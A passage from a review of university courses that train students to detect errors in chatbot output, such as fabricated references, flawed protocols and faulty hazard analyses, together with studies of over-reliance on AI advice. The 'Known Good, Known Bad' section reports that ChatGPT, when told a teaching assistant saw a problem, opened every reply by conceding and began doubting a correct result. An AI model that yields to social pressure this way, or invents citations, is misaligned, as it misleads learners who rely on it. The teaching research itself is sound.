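Vulcu uses a similar exercise in a science communication course, with an invented article on antimicrobial resistance. The article took hours to prepare because Vulcu had to research the topic and specify the problems to include. Teaching assistants mark whether students corrected the errors, so the course already produces most of the records needed to calculate a detection rate. Vulcu has not yet formally evaluated either exercise. Surveys in preparation are meant to show whether students become more confident at identifying problems,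 but confidence was a poor guide to accuracy among Deutsch and Oca's engineering students.

The University of Toronto's *Spot the Error* describes an exercise from outside the laboratory, in a third-year linguistics course of 50 students. The instructor, Safieh Moghaddam, gives students an imperfect chatbot answer without editing it, so none of the errors are planted. Students spend three to five minutes alone marking anything that seems wrong, incomplete or unsupported. In groups of two or three, they then decide whether each point is wrong, unclear or acceptable, and choose the three to five most important errors. A class discussion and a short written reflection follow.

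The group stage gives students practice in withdrawing false alarms. The engineering students would have benefited from this, since they rejected about a fifth of the correct answers. Ranking the errors would be useful for protocols too, because an error that ruins the experiment, such as the wrong indicator in a titration, matters more than a clumsy sentence. Moghaddam gives students credit for completing the exercise, regardless of how many errors they find.

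### Checking references and data

In two University of Michigan chemistry courses, students wrote essays with chatbots and had to verify every reference the chatbots supplied. A library lecture covered the risk of invented references and how to check details in databases. The university library's *Fake It ‘Til You Make It* reports that 47% of the 456 references contained at least one fabricated element, typically a wrong year, issue or volume. Despite the lecture and explicit instructions to correct their bibliographies, 49% of students' final reports still contained fabricated references.

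In an earlier count of 483 references from two upper-level chemistry courses, *Evaluating the Accuracy of AI Generated Sources in Scientific Literature* (Sevryugina and Vargas, 2025) classed 262 as correct, 96 as real but wrongly cited and 125 as fabricated. The fabricated references are the more serious errors, because a reader can still find a real paper if its citation has the wrong volume number, but a nonexistent paper cannot support a claim.

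The students may have caught most of the errors, because the 49% is the share of essays with at least one error left, not the share of errors missed. A student who started with five fabricated references and had an 87% chance of catching each one would still leave at least one in the essay about half the time. The study had no group without the lecture, so nobody knows how much the lecture helped.

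These students knew to look for invented citations, unlike the NASA scientists who did not think to check for them. Some students still did not finish checking, and the library suggests time pressure, overconfidence or loss of interest as reasons. Checking often took more than an hour, and it put some students off using chatbots for later assignments. The library recommends intermediate deadlines at which students have to show their checks.

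Checking that a reference exists is easier than judging whether it is relevant, which takes some knowledge of the subject. Only 58% of the references that students confirmed as real were relevant to the essay. A protocol can likewise name a DNA extraction kit that exists but does not work on the sample.

In a first-year course at St. Bonaventure University in New York State, students check a chatbot's answers against their own measurements. They study a solution in which a pink cobalt compound and a blue one are in equilibrium:

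K = [CoCl₄²⁻] / ([Co(H₂O)₆²⁺][Cl⁻]⁴)

Measuring K at several temperatures gives the enthalpy change ΔH° and entropy change ΔS° of the reaction, because

ln K = −ΔH°/(RT) + ΔS°/R

where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. A graph of ln K against 1/T is therefore roughly a straight line with a slope of −ΔH°/R. Heating turns the solution from pink towards blue, so K rises with temperature and ΔH° must be positive. A student who has seen the colour change has a reason to reject a negative value from a chatbot, although the colour would not reveal a value that was 20% too high.

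*Exploring generative AI application in general chemistry* (2025) describes how students first did every analysis alone, then repeated it with ChatGPT and the university's own chatbot. They then reflected on how much they trusted the chatbots' solutions and gave a final answer, the only part that staff graded for accuracy. Instructors helped with the analysis only after a student had clearly attempted the first two stages.

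Mulvey, Ogawa and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting a Common Cobalt Chloride Equilibrium Experiment with Generative Artificial Intelligence* that ChatGPT did poorly on some of the tasks but did not appear to harm students' performance. They conclude from the students' answers, the chat logs and discussions with instructors that students were "resilient to incorrect GenAI output". The order of work may explain much of that resilience, because every student already had an answer to compare with the chatbot's and the last stage included a direct question about trust.

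### Writing a procedure and then running it

At Hong Kong Baptist University, students in an upper-level chemistry course use a chatbot to design a laboratory manual for analysing real-world samples, then carry out the analysis. *Enhancing Students’ Research Capabilities in Chemistry Laboratory Courses With AI-Supported Experimental Design* (2024), an early account of the project, says the experiments are meant to validate the manuals. This is the only one of these assignments in which students use experiments to test a text that a chatbot helped to write.

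Running a protocol in the lab reveals some kinds of error better than others. Students using the faulty ammonia titration would still get a believable concentration, and they would see the error only if they also titrated a solution of known strength. Someone also has to check the manual for hazards beforehand, because students shouldn't discover a dangerous step by carrying it out.

*Supporting Undergraduate Students' Learning in Practical Chemistry Courses through AI-Supported Experimental Design* (2026) reports that independent testing and certification professionals also reviewed the manuals. In surveys and focus groups, students and staff said the course had made students more confident in doing experiments and improved skills such as critical thinking. The professionals' corrections could be better evidence about error-finding than these opinions. Comparing them with the students' corrections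 would show what the students missed, and comparing them with the laboratory results would show which errors the experiment exposed.

Wageningen University's *AI chatbots for Experimental Designs* describes a looser arrangement in a master's course in food chemistry, where 93 students could use chatbots to plan experiments but not to write reports. Staff hoped the chatbots would suggest blanks and controls that students might not think of. Of the students who answered a survey, 54% had used a chatbot, and these users rated its usefulness for experimental design at 3.3 out of 5. That rating does not show whether their designs contained more controls than other students' did. The university advises instructors to try the assignment on a chatbot first, and to show students a real example of a hallucination instead of just warning them.

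Students can practise much of this without AI. *Primary Literature as the Course Design Centerpiece in a General Chemistry Course* describes an honours course in which students critically examined the methods sections of published papers and wrote their own procedures before class, adapting them to the available equipment. The paper argues that undergraduates almost never learn to read methods sections in this way. If so, students who are asked to criticise a chatbot's protocol may not have been taught how to do it.

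### Learning the general method first

In *How AI Helped My Students Understand Procedures and Summarize Information*, Stacy O'Reilly of Butler University describes replacing an assignment that had failed. Students in an inorganic synthesis course used to find a published paper with a reaction similar to their own and base a procedure on it. O'Reilly wanted them to learn the general method, but they skimmed the experimental section and substituted their own reagents, or rewrote the paper's procedure.

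Students now ask a chatbot how chemists use a Grignard reagent, a magnesium compound that can form bonds between carbon atoms, and hand in a summary before the session. O'Reilly found the chatbot's account accurate and thought that students understood the reasons for each step better than in earlier years. Water destroys Grignard reagents, and a student who knows this may object to a protocol that doesn't mention drying the glassware.

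The assignment works only if the chatbot gets the general method right. This is likely for a technique that chemists have refined for over a century, and less likely for one that appeared last year.

O'Reilly also had students use AI to write a hazard statement from a safety data sheet. Few had read the sheets before, and afterwards students began asking AI about hazards on their own. O'Reilly thinks this improves safety, and it probably does if they would otherwise have read nothing. But a student who doesn't read the sheet can't notice what the AI summary left out.

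### Comparing hazard analyses

Toomey and Cardenas (2026), in *The AI Consultant*, followed about 65 final-year chemical engineering students at the University of South Florida. In a process safety course, teams first did their own hazard and operability study of a hydrogenation reactor. In this type of study, people divide a process into parts and consider what would happen in each if, for example, the flow stopped, increased or reversed. Each student then had ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot draw the piping and analyse the same reactor.

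The chatbots covered 12 or more parts of the process, compared with about six in the students' analyses, but many of their questions did not apply. They also raised possibilities students might have overlooked, including reverse flow and a vacuum forming as the reactor cooled. The tutor in the astrophysics course had likewise been useful for suggesting what might be missing. The chatbots' diagrams were much worse, and some showed cooling water flowing into the product.

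The method may be as valuable as the comparison, because it makes people ask about things the text does not mention. For the titration protocol, asking "what if we reversed the order?" would draw attention to how the acid and water are mixed, and asking "what if the acid is not exactly 0.10 M?" would lead to the missing standardisation. No course seems to have tested this method on chatbot protocols.

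The following semester, the students could use AI as they liked, with no instruction. Many of their 17 teams described it as unreliable for calculations, and some banned it in their team contracts. Toomey and Cardenas conclude that seeing AI fail made the students more sceptical. That may be true, but the two instructors had not surveyed the students beforehand and had no comparison class. Some earlier courses had prohibited AI, so the students may have arrived with doubts. The students also knew that their instructors wanted them to discuss AI's weaknesses. Toomey and Cardenas plan to survey next year's students before the first assignment.

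### What the courses measured

| Assignment | Students | What staff recorded | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed statement of purpose, McMaster | Biochemistry laboratory course | No evaluation yet | None |
| Spot the error, Toronto | 50 third-year linguistics students | Completion and written reflections | None |
| Reference checking, Michigan | Two chemistry courses | Fabricated references, including those left in final reports | None |
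| Cobalt chloride, St. Bonaventure | First-year chemistry | Answers at each stage and chat logs | Students' own answers without AI |
| Manual design, Hong Kong Baptist | Upper-level chemistry | Surveys, focus groups and outside review of the manuals | None reported |
| Experimental design, Wageningen | 93 master's students | Survey | Workload in the previous year, when the course differed in other ways |
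| General method, Butler | Inorganic synthesis | Instructor's impressions | Instructor's impressions of earlier years |
| Hazard analysis, South Florida | About 65 final-year students | Submitted work and reflections | None |

Only the Michigan evaluation counted the errors that remained after students finished checking. St. Bonaventure's design could measure how often students gave up a right answer for a chatbot's wrong one, which is closer to a measure of reliance. The other evaluations mostly recorded what people thought of the assignment. Students can enjoy a course and find it useful without getting better at catching mistakes, and they may learn more from a frustrating hour in a reference database than they realize.

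### Known good, known bad

Instructors who want to count errors need material with a known answer. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, proposes a way to prepare it, based on how chemists test an instrument with a sample of known value. The procedure tests whether a chatbot can catch mistakes in laboratory results.

1. An instructor prepares a set of results and independently verifies the figures.
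2. The instructor makes a copy and changes exactly one fact.
3. In a separate conversation for each version, the user asks the chatbot to calculate the yield and evaluate the results, without hinting that anything is wrong.
4. The user asks whether the chatbot is sure, adding that a teaching assistant thinks there is a problem but not what it is.
5. The user asks for a line-by-line check for anything impossible or inconsistent.
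6. Someone who knows the chemistry scores the replies and checks the arithmetic separately.

In July 2026, Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, tried this on the free version of ChatGPT, using results from a teaching experiment that makes adipic acid from cyclohexene and hydrogen peroxide. In the correct version of the results, 2.23 g of cyclohexene could produce at most 3.97 g of adipic acid, and the student obtained 2.20 g, a yield of about 55.5%.

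ChatGPT caught three of the five changes at the neutral stage: a yield of 121%, a melting point about 18 °C too low and a misread infrared spectrum. It missed a version with far too little peroxide and one with 2.75 litres of cyclohexene instead of 2.75 millilitres. It caught both after the challenge about the teaching assistant, leaving none for the line-by-line check.

The mistake with the litres shows how a sensible-looking calculation can hide an error. With a thousand times too much cyclohexene, the peroxide would run out first, so ChatGPT calculated the yield from the peroxide and got a believable 51.2%. When challenged, it identified the probable unit error but kept the 51.2%. With the correct volume, the cyclohexene runs out first and the yield is 55.5%. A student who saw ChatGPT find the error might well trust its correction too.

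When challenged on the sound version, ChatGPT kept the right yield but began to raise doubts, and later called the melting point "almost too good". In all six conversations, it began its reply to the challenge by conceding that the teaching assistant might be right. Asking a chatbot "are you sure?" may therefore uncover a real error, but it can also produce objections to a sound protocol.

These results come from one run of each version and a single chemistry experiment, and Lavinda knew which version was which when scoring the replies. Some of the altered versions changed more than one thing. For example, the one with the wrong melting point also described the product as pure. The three requests always came in the same order, so the mention of a teaching assistant may have mattered less than asking again.

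Lavinda has not yet tested the procedure with learners. In the proposed classroom version, students would create their own pair of cases, run the conversations and redo the calculations by hand. An instructor could also give the two versions to the students instead of to the chatbot. That would measure both the errors students miss and their false alarms, which none of the courses above has reported together.

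Students in one of Lavinda's courses already do a related exercise. They use seven prompts to question a chatbot about carrageenan, an additive in a protein shake, asking for more evidence as they go. They then check whether each citation exists and, separately, whether it supports the claim. Lavinda has published the exercise but no student results.

### When nobody mentions an error

In most of these assignments, instructors tell students, more or less openly, that the text is flawed. It is unclear whether students who learn to find errors this way will look for them without a warning. The statistics learners were not asked to judge each reply, and they reported few of their chatbot's errors.

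The best evidence that practice can carry over to new topics comes from French pupils aged 13 to 15. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 76 pupils attended a two-hour workshop where they criticised chatbot answers and improved poor prompts. Two days later, they and 40 pupils who had not attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems on topics the workshop had not covered. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the researchers did not tell the pupils that half of these prompts lacked necessary information.

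Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group. Both groups accepted good prompts about equally often, so the workshop pupils had probably not just become suspicious of all prompts, although the test for a difference between the two kinds of prompt was inconclusive.

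The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than randomly assigning individual pupils, and two days is a short time. The workshop also did not cover checking facts against outside sources. A pupil who notices that a question lacks information may still believe a wrong answer to a good question.

Written advice alone has done less well. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave a randomly chosen group of final-year high school students a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. All the students then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time, and reading the text did not lower that rate. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes image classification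 experiments in which calls for scepticism did not improve people's performance with faulty AI advice and tended to make it worse.

Even detailed teaching about a model's weaknesses can make people worse at predicting some of its failures. After Stringham and colleagues taught participants a model's error patterns, the participants predicted its failures better on questions from ten subjects but worse on questions from four.

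The results may differ because the French pupils practised while the Estonian team's students only read, but the two studies also measured different things, so comparing them can't show whether practice made the difference. A course could make its exercises more realistic by gradually giving students less warning about errors. Staff might first tell students how many errors a protocol contains, then say only that it may contain none, and finally assign a protocol as ordinary preparation with no warning. Staff would correct any planted error before work begins.

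### Basics first or early practice

An instructor of second-year organic chemistry laboratories at the University of Waterloo in Canada does not permit generative AI. According to the university's page explaining the policy, students at this stage may not recognise wrong output. The page gives the example of thin-layer chromatography, which separates substances by how far they travel up a coated plate. A chatbot might correctly advise students to consider solubility and the distances travelled, but not mention that a volatile substance could evaporate or that some substances do not show up under an ultraviolet lamp. A beginner would see nothing wrong with the answer and have no reason to ask for more.

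Vulcu also worries that students who use AI too early will bypass the thinking they need to learn. Some evidence suggests that knowledge of the subject helps. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), students who knew more about programming were better at accepting good AI advice and rejecting misleading advice (correlation 0.37). But enjoyment of demanding thinking correlated just as strongly with this ability. Some of the apparent benefit of knowledge may therefore come from a general willingness to work things out, which teaching the basics would not necessarily change.

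A ban on chatbots applies to the work students hand in, but staff can't see what students read the night before. That is a reason to let students make mistakes with a chatbot while an instructor is there to correct the mistakes. *Assignment Promoting Use of Generative AI as an Active Learning Tool* (2026) argues that first-year students can learn responsible AI use alongside general chemistry, and has them judge a chatbot's answers to advanced questions. Advanced questions are an odd choice because beginners have little knowledge to judge the answers with. They would have a better chance of finding a mistake and proving it in a routine dilution.

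Some departments limit chatbots instead of banning them. *Advancing Lab-Based Guidance Using an AI-Driven Virtual Assistant* (Maher, Bouchard and Shen, 2026) describes a project at Imperial College London, where one instructor may have to support more than 80 students. The project aims to build an assistant for particular experiments, because a general chatbot has no information about a session's data or aims and may mislead students. Tuveri and Riggio, whose astrophysics students used a restricted tutor, argue that such tools still need clear rules on permitted uses and routines for checking answers.

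Instructors can also allow AI and then test what students understand. Grazioli (2025) recommends letting students write code with AI, including in laboratory courses, but requiring them to explain every line in a one-to-one oral exam. The same exam would suit protocols. A student who could not explain why step 4 calls for phenolphthalein would learn this before opening the acid. At five minutes each, though, examining 80 students would take nearly seven hours.

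Instructors can reconcile the two positions more easily within a single assignment than across a degree. First-year students at St. Bonaventure use chatbots only after attempting the analysis themselves, so they still get the practice that trainees may lose when AI does the work first. Students must know enough to make an attempt, and whether they do depends more on the technique than on their year of study. A first-year student may be ready to check a chatbot's dilution calculation by the second week, while a doctoral student who has never run a chromatography column may first need to learn the basics from a manual or a colleague.

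None of these courses has compared the two approaches directly. A department with two parallel groups could do so by allowing chatbots from the first week in one and from mid-semester in the other. Near the end of the semester, it could give both groups the same protocol containing an error, without telling them about the error.
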